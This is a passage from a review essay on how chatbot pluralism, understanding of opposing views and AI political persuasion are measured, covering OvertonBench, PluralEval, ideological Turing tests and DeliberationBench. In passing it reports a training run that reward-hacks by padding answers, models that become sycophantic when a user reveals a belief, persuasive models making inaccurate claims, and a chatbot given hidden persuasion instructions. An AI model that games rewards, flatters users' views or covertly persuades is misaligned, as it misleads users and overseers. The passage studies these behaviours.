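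Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest score of any model. In June 2026 their project website still put the number of assessed models at eight. Developers have since released successors to all of these systems, so the scores are more informative about the method than about the chatbots people use now.

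### The aim behind the rating question

Poole-Dayan and colleagues justify the benchmark mainly by its value for public debate. They warn that chatbots that leave out viewpoints may distort deliberation and marginalize communities. But their rating question asks people whether they feel represented, which belongs to the aim of voice. The benchmark serves that aim better than most measures do, because participants, not researchers, define the viewpoints through their own statements and votes, and the people who hold a viewpoint judge whether an answer represents it well.

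Voice also requires that a group can affect the system, and OvertonBench participants can affect only the score. If the eight people who opposed carbon rules felt ignored, the benchmark recorded it, but no developer had to respond.

The study did not test whether readers came to understand views they don't hold. A high rating from supporters of gun rights shows that they recognised their view in the answer, but not whether a supporter of gun control who read the same answer could then explain why people hold that view. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask readers to write out the opposing case and have people who hold that view judge the result. They already had the groups to do the judging. They also did not measure opinions before and after reading, so the ratings cannot show whether an answer persuaded anybody. That matters for an answer like o4-mini's on carbon, which represented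 49 people by arguing their side. On the political questions, the models with higher OvertonScores tended to be the ones that raters in the Model Slant study had found more slanted.

### Checking that people hold the listed views

Coverage measures what an answer leaves out but ignores what it should never have included. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with a second quantity, validity. If *H* is the set of viewpoints that people hold and *A* is the set that an answer lists, then:

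Coverage = |A ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |A ∩ H| / |A|

Coverage and validity have the same numerator, the number of listed viewpoints that people really hold. An answer that lists exactly the three positions on car-free streets has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 1. If it adds six positions that nobody in the city holds, coverage is still 1 but validity falls to 3/9, or 0.33. The student reading it could not tell which three matter. Repetition causes a similar problem, so Wu and Bodhwani also want testers to remove paraphrases before counting.

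Both formulas depend on a matching rule, because an answer rarely uses the same words as the people it describes. A rule that is too strict misses accurate paraphrases, and one that is too loose accepts anything on the same topic. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution about using language models to do the matching, though the models are an obvious choice. The team took 762 opinions for and against 100 propositions from the debate website Kialo and found related comments on Reddit. GPT-4o then rewrote each opinion as five arguments of about 100 words in the style of those comments, for a total of 3,810. People who checked a sample of 100 arguments rated their fidelity to the original opinions at 4.92 out of 5.

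Nie and colleagues gave models three tasks: count the distinct opinions in a mixed passage, match arguments to the opinions behind them, and identify the overall stance of a passage. The models often counted too many opinions. They also misread concessions, where a writer grants the other side a point before rejecting its conclusion. For example, one argument in the dataset concedes that Marvel is good at ensemble stories but claims that DC has the better characters.

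A judge with these weaknesses could credit a chatbot twice for one view worded two ways, or credit it for a view it mentioned only to dismiss. But PERSPECTRA tests how well models read arguments, not whether their own answers are pluralistic. It also has no data on how many people hold each opinion.

### When the user reveals an opinion

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) measures both coverage and validity, which it calls recall and precision. Its framework, PluralEval, takes viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conduct. It splits the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion and summarizes each group. The researchers then ask a model to list opinions that people might hold, and a language model checks which of these match the summaries.

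On 100 test pairs, half of them true matches, this matcher agreed with human raters 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of its errors were lenient: it accepted opinions that were on the same topic but differed in substance, which inflates both coverage and validity. Mundada and colleagues told their peer reviewers that this leniency does not affect comparisons because it applies to all models. That is true only if the models are equally specific, because a lenient matcher raises scores more for a model that writes vague, general opinions.

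One reviewer asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a rater would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge this, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view. But unlike PluralEval, it doesn't check what a model adds. Its participants also had to write an opinion, whereas Reddit users had chosen to join the discussion. Reddit users are disproportionately male, though, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

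Mundada and colleagues' main finding is that the models were sycophantic when the prompt revealed what the user believed. The models left out opposing views, which reduced coverage, and became worse at judging popularity. In a follow-up test on threads about personal conduct, GPT-4.1 had to say which of two opinions had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

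Vishwarupe and colleagues criticize tests of pluralism for overlooking what happens once a user has shown an opinion. The criticism applies to OvertonBench, where every participant rated the same eight answers to a question and the models were given no information about who would read them. Its scores may therefore overstate how well models represent different viewpoints in ordinary conversations, where a resident, for example, is likely to open with a complaint about parking.

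PluralEval also makes it easier for models to score well because its prompts explicitly request a list of opinions, which few users do. A reviewer suggested scoring ordinary single answers instead, which Mundada and colleagues left for later work.

Pooling many answers makes a model's coverage look even broader. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared human book reviews from Goodreads with sets of 100 or more model-written reviews. It grouped the sentences by meaning and checked which groups appeared in the models' reviews and how often. Some models and prompts covered nearly the whole range, but the rarer perspectives appeared much less often than in human reviews, so someone who read only one generated review would probably miss them.

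### Training models for coverage

Developers can train for coverage once they can measure it. An early system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), left the main model unchanged and added smaller models, each trained on text from a particular community. The smaller models commented on a question, and the main model combined their comments into one answer. This design makes it easy to see where each perspective came from, but as Wu and Bodhwani point out, no method of combining comments can supply the perspective of a community that has no model.

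The evaluation used 3,132 situations, such as taking down the web forum 4chan, each with a list of relevant values, such as free speech. Software estimated how many of the listed values each answer reflected, without asking people whether they felt represented. In a separate test, people and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and chose the more pluralistic one. Such a comparison can show that one answer is better than another, but both may still leave out most of the viewpoints.

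Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to cover many perspectives without being told to. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, a formula scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Their score, or reward, has three parts:

Reward = coverage + uniqueness + format

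Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and it is worth up to 1.5 points. Matching is one to one, so five versions of the same argument cannot count as five matches. Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives left after merging near-duplicates, and it is worth up to 0.3 points. Format is worth up to 0.2 points for a consistent layout.

The gains were large on the researchers' own test, which estimates how fully an answer expresses the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 27.3 out of 100 when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without being asked for them. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when prompted for multiple perspectives, and a rebuilt version of Modular Pluralism also scored 39.2.

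On an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the same training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428, still below GPT-5.4's 0.441. That is a 27% improvement, compared with 73% on the researchers' own test. Part of the larger gain probably reflects the model learning the kind of perspective found in its training data. A language model generated those perspectives and people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the perspectives may favour the values of majority groups. The OvertonBench result is better evidence of real progress because its viewpoints come from participants, although a language model still supplied the ratings. These scores are not comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 from the human study, because the judge and the procedure were different.

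### Length and added views

Fu and colleagues also trained a version without the uniqueness reward. After about 20 training steps, its answers kept getting longer. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score by padding its answers instead of finding distinct perspectives. With the uniqueness reward, answers settled at a stable length with no loss of coverage. But when uniqueness had as much weight as coverage, the test score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

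Measuring uniqueness does not remove the need to measure validity. If an answer lists six perspectives, of which three match a reference and two are near-duplicates of each other, its uniqueness is 5/6, or 0.83, and its validity is 3/6, or 0.5. If the model invents four more perspectives that differ from one another and from the first six, uniqueness rises to 9/10 but validity drops to 3/10. Coverage stays the same, so the reward does not discourage inventing more perspectives.

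OvertonScore is open to the same objection. Its formula has no term for length or validity, so an answer can never lose points directly for adding another viewpoint, even one that nobody holds. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead scores how much each side approves of the whole response, so a passage that irritates one side can lower the score.

The best defence of OvertonScore is that human raters may supply the missing penalty. Someone who finds their view in one sentence out of forty might give the answer a 2, and the viewpoint would then count as uncovered. We don't know how often this happens, because the rating question is about representation and a patient rater could give the same answer a 5. Poole-Dayan and colleagues hope to study how wordiness and hedging, among other influences, affect ratings. They could test the effect of wordiness by showing members of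 the same group a short answer and a padded one that make the same case for the group's view.

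## The ideological Turing test: measuring whether readers understand the other side

The ideological Turing test measures whether people understand a view they don't hold, which OvertonBench did not test. Participants argue for a position they reject, and pass if its real supporters accept the argument. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation.

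The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011. In the version that LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* quotes, Caplan would join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was not a liberal. The economist Paul Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. The questioning makes the test hard, because someone who knows only the slogans will struggle with follow-up questions. The researchers who later ran the test with large samples left out the questioning.

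### Three disputes in the UK

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of the disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might.

A separate group of 1,200 people, 200 from each side, judged the reasons. Each judge read 60 reasons and rated how much they agreed with each one from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writer was on. The researchers had put every reason into the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles", and had removed insults. These edits kept the judges from guessing a writer's side, but they also removed a common clue that a writer was describing the other side's view.

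Brand and colleagues scored the imitations in two ways. Under the absolute standard, an imitation passes if a judge from the imitated side rates it 6 or 7 ("agree" or "strongly agree"). The relative standard sets the pass mark at the average rating that people gave to genuine reasons from their own side, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Who imitated whom | Mean rating of genuine reasons | Mean rating of imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
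|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

The two standards differ most in their results for vegans. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, which lowered the relative pass mark to 4, "neither agree nor disagree". Vegans could therefore pass the relative standard with reasons that non-vegans did not endorse.

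The mean ratings are easier to interpret. Imitations scored 0.03 to 0.75 points below genuine reasons on the seven-point scale, with the largest gaps on vaccines. Brand and colleagues take these results as evidence of high mutual understanding, but they leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low.

People who passed also tended to think better of their opponents. The difference was small on Brexit, where 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the relative standard the figures were 58% and 56%. Far more non-vegans than vegans passed under the absolute standard, so the larger gap may mostly reflect what non-vegans think of vegans. The study had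 no such ratings for vaccines.

Even where the link holds, it is unclear whether understanding opponents reduces hostility or less hostile people try harder to imitate them fairly. People who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did no better on the test, though Brand and colleagues had expected them to. On veganism, they did worse by the absolute standard.

### How much room is left for AI

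*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* came closer to Caplan's idea by asking judges to spot the pretenders. It used 2019 data from 1,648 Americans. Of these, 902 each wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomly assigned the party each writer had to claim, so about half were pretending, and paid a bonus to any writer who convinced most readers. The other 746 participants each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling real from fake.

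The readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. One statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

Judges already can't tell a Democrat's imitation of a Republican from the real thing, so reading a chatbot's balanced answer can't improve the Democrat's score. A trial that used this version of the test would probably find no effect, however good the answer was.

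The result may reflect an easy task more than mutual understanding. Americans hear about the two parties constantly, and participants had to write only 100 words and answer no follow-up questions. The researchers point to a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the US health insurance law. Pretending to oppose car-free streets might be harder still, because a supporter who has never needed a taxi to stop at the door may not think of that objection.

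Scoring the range of reasons would also leave more room for scores to improve. Suppose opponents of car-free streets have six main reasons and a supporter can state two of them perfectly. Both would pass, but the supporter's coverage, as OvertonBench uses the term for answers, would be only 2/6. Brand and colleagues say that open-mindedness depends on knowing the variety of reasons people have, although they score each reason separately.

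### Four outcomes that researchers call understanding

A supporter of car-free streets can *state the opposing case* if they can write out the disabled-access objection so well that wheelchair users accept it as a fair statement of their view. Someone with *correct beliefs about opponents* might know that most of them would accept a bus lane, but not why. Surveys measure a *feeling of understanding* when they ask people how well they understand the other side. *Warmer feelings* means liking opponents more, which a resident can do without knowing any of their reasons.

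The American writers predicted what share of readers would believe them. Their average prediction was about right, but a writer's prediction was unrelated to that writer's success. A chatbot may therefore make people feel they understand the other side without teaching them anything about it.

Many of the experimental results below are effect sizes (*d*), meaning the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

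### Conversations with a simulated opponent

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) checked people's beliefs about their opponents against the facts. In one of their five studies, 500 Democrats and Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5, and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy while it played such a person. Afterwards, their guesses were 0.39 points more accurate (*d* = 0.46).

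Democrats gained more than Republicans (0.71 against 0.22) because they had more to learn. They had assumed the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately favoured them.

This study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice. The chatbots were also inaccurate. The simulated Republican scored 3.08 on environmental attitudes, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. Talking to it helped Democrats because their own guesses were even further off. The same conversation could make someone who already knew what Republicans think less accurate.

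The evidence on warmth is stronger, because Lira Luttges and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random. In a study of 679 Democrats, those who talked to a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100. Those who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders, rated Republicans at 17. In another study, 67% of people who had talked to a simulated opponent chose talking to a real one over thinking about their own death for three minutes, compared with 61% of the cats-versus-dogs group.

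In a study of 1,104 Democrats by Lira Luttges and colleagues, a five-minute conversation produced a 9.8-point advantage in warmth. A week later the advantage was 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from zero in the main analysis, though a second analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect had survived. The researchers did not retest the accuracy of people's beliefs.

### Feeling that one understands

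In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion. In the first experiment, 811 Americans talked to GPT-4o for six minutes about US support for Ukraine. One version of the chatbot tried to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and a neutral version discussed the topic without trying to change their minds.

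The persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the neutral one did, and the effect was still detectable a month later. Its users also reported understanding their opponents better, although they didn't like those opponents any more than the neutral chatbot's users did. But Walter had instructed the neutral chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion, so part of the difference could come from that chatbot making its users feel they understood the other side less.

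The gain did not appear in the second experiment, which compared a persuasive chatbot, a human persuader and a written list of arguments about immigration. People who used the chatbot felt they understood their opponents about as well as before, though they came to see their opponents' moral values as slightly closer to their own.

The written list, with five arguments for immigration and five against, is the closest to a many-sided answer in these experiments. Its readers moved towards the middle but said they understood their opponents less well than before. Perhaps they realised from the list how much they had not known. They might have been better at stating the opposing case, but Walter did not ask them to try.

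### Arguing with a chatbot or against one's own view

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) varied who had to make the case against the participant's view. Of their 527 American participants, 58 wrote an essay alone and 469 argued with GPT-5.1. Some of those 469 defended their own view against the chatbot, while the rest had to argue against their own view as the chatbot defended it.

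Hearing the other side from the chatbot had the larger immediate effect, both in reducing affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own side and the other (*d* = 0.21), and in changing opinions (*d* = 0.20). People who defended their own view against the chatbot reported taking the other side's perspective more than people who defended it in an essay (*d* = 0.74).

Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot reduced self-reported perspective-taking compared with writing the same kind of essay alone (*d* = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot discouraged people from reconsidering their real view by defending it articulately. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view did not do so, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

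The essay comparisons include only 58 people, divided between two tasks. A third of all participants did not return for the second session two weeks later. By then, the drop in polarization among those who had defended their own view had disappeared. People who had argued against their own view reported a small rise in general perspective-taking between the sessions, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and treat the result as a hypothesis.

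*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment in which 203 students argued either their own side or the opposite one. Some debated another student, not an AI, in an anonymous chat, while the others only wrote. Participants earned more if judges thought they made the better argument and really believed it.

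Writing for the opposite side moved opinions by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, and debating for it moved them by 0.61. Most of each shift remained about two weeks later. About 60% of those who wrote for the opposite side felt warmer towards opponents right after the exercise, but only 38% did at the follow-up. Among those who debated for the opposite side, the share stayed close to half.

These results don't show that debate makes warmth last, because Gamba and colleagues randomly assigned people to a side but not to debating or writing. The debates took place in 2023 and early 2024, and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, around a presidential election. Only 50 people were in the writing groups, and the differences in warmth between the four groups were too uncertain to rank the groups.

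In Gamba and colleagues' study, students who convinced the judges did not reliably change more than students who failed to. This fits poorly with the idea that people warm to their opponents because they learn to state the opposing case. The judges assessed each student only once, so the results can't show whether the exercise made anyone better at stating that case.

| Study | Stating the opposing case | Correct beliefs about opponents | Feeling of understanding | Warmer feelings |
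|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Hostility, on two topics |
| *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* | Yes | No | Predicted success only | No |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Walter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gamba and colleagues | Once, with no earlier score | No | No | Yes |

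### The missing trial

Some of the studies used AI and others tested whether people could state the opposing case, but none did both. A limited search found no trial that gave people an AI answer presenting several views and then measured how well they understood the other side.

Several studies come close to measuring whether AI outputs help readers understand the other side. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) tested readers before and after they read AI-written news about scientific findings, not political disputes. Those who read articles from a model tuned to help people learn answered more questions correctly afterwards than those who read ordinary AI articles, but their improvement was not significantly larger. A trial therefore needs a test before reading as well as after.

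*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) studied people who wrote essays with a chatbot's help. Eight writers who had first given only arguments against the proposal later added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They may have learned those arguments or merely copied them while the chatbot was available.

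In Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues' *AI-Voyager* (2026), 24 people read two bills on AI regulation with and without "lenses", which explained the text from standpoints such as a developer's, a policymaker's or a civilian's. The researchers report which lenses people chose, what they asked and what they wanted to change in the bills. People often chose a lens for its style of explanation as well as its viewpoint, and they rarely checked the cited passages.

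Language models are cheaper than human readers but may be unreliable substitutes for them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested AI rewrites of partisan news on both people and simulated readers, and the simulations overestimated how well the rewrites worked. Replacing emotive words with milder ones had no detectable effect on real conservative readers.

### Reasons the answer never gives

Readers can learn only the reasons they encounter. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, defines *epistemic diversity* as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model gives, and measures it as coverage of all the valid answers to a question.

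This differs from representing groups. Suppose drivers, cyclists and wheelchair users each have five distinct arguments about car-free streets. An answer with one argument from each group treats them equally but leaves out twelve of the fifteen arguments.

The experiments used questions with less disputed answers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but models asked ten times for a proof gave only Euclid's. When asked to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

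Models can often give more varied answers than they do at first. The study separates *accessible* diversity, which appears in response to ordinary prompts, from *latent* diversity, which appears when a tester keeps asking for new answers and rules out the earlier ones. In the worst case, accessible diversity was a hundredth of latent diversity. Asking for alternatives in follow-up messages recovered more names than asking for several at once, though some models then began to make names up. A student could use the same approach by asking a chatbot what other objections people have to car-free streets.

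Evidence from proofs and physicists is a weak guide to political disputes, where people also disagree about which answers are valid. *Argument Collapse* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing human and AI essays on 195 debates from *The New York Times*. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% for the models. Most of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human had written, but they were so repetitive that a reader who consulted five chatbots might get the same argument from all of them.

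### Disagreement that survives the conversation

A good first answer may not survive the user's objections, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues want to judge models in conversation. In the score they proposed in May 2026, human coders look at the reply a model gives after a user has insisted on a contested view without offering any new reason:

Score = average of S × G × R

*S* is 1 if the reply states the limits of the view it expresses, and *G* is 1 if it names the opposing view or the evidence against the user. Otherwise each is 0. *R* is 1 if the model changes its position for a good reason or holds firm and explains why, 0.5 if the change is partly a response to pressure, and 0 if the model simply gives in. Stock phrases such as "it depends" do not count toward any score.

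Because the parts of the score are multiplied, a chatbot that keeps defending the case for current access and explains it well still gets 0 if it doesn't say that this is one view among several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.21 over 198 conversations, and GPT-4o averaged 0.14 over 100. Claude moved towards the user's view in 73% of conversations. It stated the limits of a view in 25% of its first replies and 12% of its second.

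The researchers wrote the user's messages as a stress test, so these rates do not describe ordinary conversations. The score also measures only the model's replies, not the reader's understanding. A reply could get full marks for naming the opposing view in one sentence, even if it explained very little about why opponents disagree. Still, the results suggest that a trial of understanding should include a conversation as well as a fixed answer, because when a user pushes back, the model may stop presenting the argument the trial is meant to teach.

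### A trial that would test understanding

Researchers could run such a trial on the car-free plan. They would first need a pilot to confirm that supporters and opponents find each other hard to imitate, because if everyone already passes the test, it can't show improvement.

They would then randomly assign each reader either a many-sided answer or an answer of the same length that argued only for the reader's existing view. If the lengths differed, a better result might simply come from having more to read.

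Adding a group that reads only the opposing case would make the trial more informative. These readers might well do best, since everything they read would be about the view they are tested on. If so, the many-sided answer would need a different justification, such as protecting readers from one-sided persuasion.

Participants would write out the opposing case before reading the AI's answer and again afterwards, without looking back at it. People who hold the opposing view would read these statements mixed with genuine ones, without knowing who wrote them or what the writers had read, and say which seemed genuine. Researchers would also count the distinct reasons in each statement. Separate questions would cover what participants believed about their opponents, how well they felt they understood them, how warmly they felt towards them, and whether their own opinions had changed, so that persuasion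 would not be counted as understanding.

The readers would take the test again about two weeks later without rereading the answer. Right after reading, people can repeat phrases they have just seen, and immediate effects can fade, as warmth did in Lira Luttges and colleagues' study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) between two groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group at the retest. If a third dropped out, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, they would have to start with nearly 600 in each.

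They would also have to make sure participants wrote the statements themselves. The American writers of 2019 did not have ChatGPT, but anyone taking the test at home now could ask a chatbot to imitate the other side. Supervised sessions would prevent this. They would also let the judges question the writers, as Caplan first proposed.

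## DeliberationBench: judging how a model changes people's opinions

People who read the opposing case may learn its arguments and also change their minds. The student wants to learn the arguments, but the official who polices referendum campaigns worries that people will change their minds. Many experiments show that chatbots can change people's political opinions, but far fewer were designed to establish which changes are acceptable.

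### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models, and rated the statements again. The models had instructions to persuade them to take a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

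A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points further than the control group. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a 27% increase. Storytelling and moral appeals worked less well than facts, and giving the model personal details about the participant added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

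Factual claims persuaded people best, but many were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims in a conversation. A test that measured only the change in opinion would not detect them.

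Those models were instructed to persuade, but people often just want information from a chatbot. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, tested that situation with 1,500 Americans. They first put policy questions to 31 models, then picked models that took extreme positions on particular topics. Each participant answered four policy questions and had to discuss a random selection of them with one of these models before answering.

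About two-thirds of the participants' messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked for the model's position. Even so, talking to a model made people 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing.

People typically spent nearly four minutes on a question with a chatbot and 16 seconds without one, so thinking longer could explain some of the difference, but only if extra thought tended to lead people to the model's answer. The experiment can't rule this out, and it matters for deciding whether the influence was acceptable.

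These experiments also put people into a political conversation that they might never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

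The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as far. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by about 1 point, an effect not distinguishable from zero. The chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never had it come up.

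The official therefore needs to know how often voters discuss politics with a chatbot, as well as how persuasive it is. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that put requests for a voting recommendation at about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. That share can still include many voters, because the total number of conversations is very large.

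### Separating good influence from bad

A chatbot that never changed anyone's opinion would satisfy the official, but it would be useless. Suppose a resident opposes the car-free plan because they mistakenly think it will keep ambulances out. If a chatbot corrects the mistake and the resident then supports the plan, that change of opinion is not a problem.

A test of how a model influences opinions needs a standard for telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and many tests have none. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares models by how strongly they persuade people. Some participants talk to a chatbot, while others watch an unrelated video or a video of a human advocate. This comparison doesn't show whether a model's influence is good.

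Truth is one possible standard. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked people in the UK how much they believed misinformation about topics such as immigration and climate change. Participants then researched some of the topics using a chatbot or internet search. The chatbots improved political knowledge about as much as searching did. This standard works for beliefs about ambulances, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one resident's quieter street against another's longer walk to a taxi.

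### Deliberative polls as the standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for such questions. It compares how opinions change after people talk to a chatbot with how they change after a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the survey again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

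One such poll, America in One Room, brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that experts from both parties vetted the briefing material. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, also surveyed a control group that did not attend. Participants moved closer together on policy and became less hostile towards the other party.

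DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four polls. More than half of them come from a poll about chatbots themselves.

| Deliberative poll | US participants | Proposals used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | 9 | Give every adult $1,000 a month |
| Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | 12 | End greenhouse gas emissions from coal, ideally by 2035 |
| Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | 8 | Make federal election day a national holiday |
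| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | 36 | Make chatbots as human-like as possible if users are informed |

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant rated the proposals in one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout.

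The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, their only instruction for the political conversations was to keep their name and maker secret, so that people's feelings about a brand would not affect the results. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said that talking to the model had changed their views.

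The benchmark calculates two numbers for each proposal:

Chat shift = average rating after the conversation − average rating before it

Poll shift = average rating after deliberation − average rating before it

It then tests whether the two shifts are positively associated across proposals. They were, for the proposals on US policy (*p* = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (*p* = 0.01), where *p* is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if the shifts were unrelated. The travel group showed no detectable association on either set (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26).

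These figures are evidence that a match exists, but they don't show that it is close. Opinions on some proposals can move in opposite directions even when the overall pattern is positive. The travel result is also less decisive than it looks, because that group was a third the size of the other, and a match is harder to detect in a smaller group.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion. They may have used similar arguments, but the experiment could also have missed real differences, since only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. Users rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was, but it changed their opinions about as much. Developers therefore can't use satisfaction ratings in place of measuring how opinions change.

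A large share of the proposals are about chatbots, which is a problem because the models may argue less well against chatbots than for them. For example, a user might be discussing with a chatbot whether chatbots should be allowed to draw on people's past conversations. The travel group helps rule out the possibility that any conversation with a chatbot would have produced the match, but it can't show whether the models argued both sides equally well.

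### The same average with a wider spread

Two groups can have the same average shift even if their members' opinions changed differently. Suppose four residents rate the car-free plan from 0 to 10. The table compares two ways their ratings might change.

| | Four residents' ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| After a deliberative poll | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
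| After separate chats | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

The average rises by half a point in both cases, so DeliberationBench's main comparison would show no difference between them. But the poll has brought the residents' opinions closer together, while the chats have strengthened supporters' views and left opponents' views unchanged.

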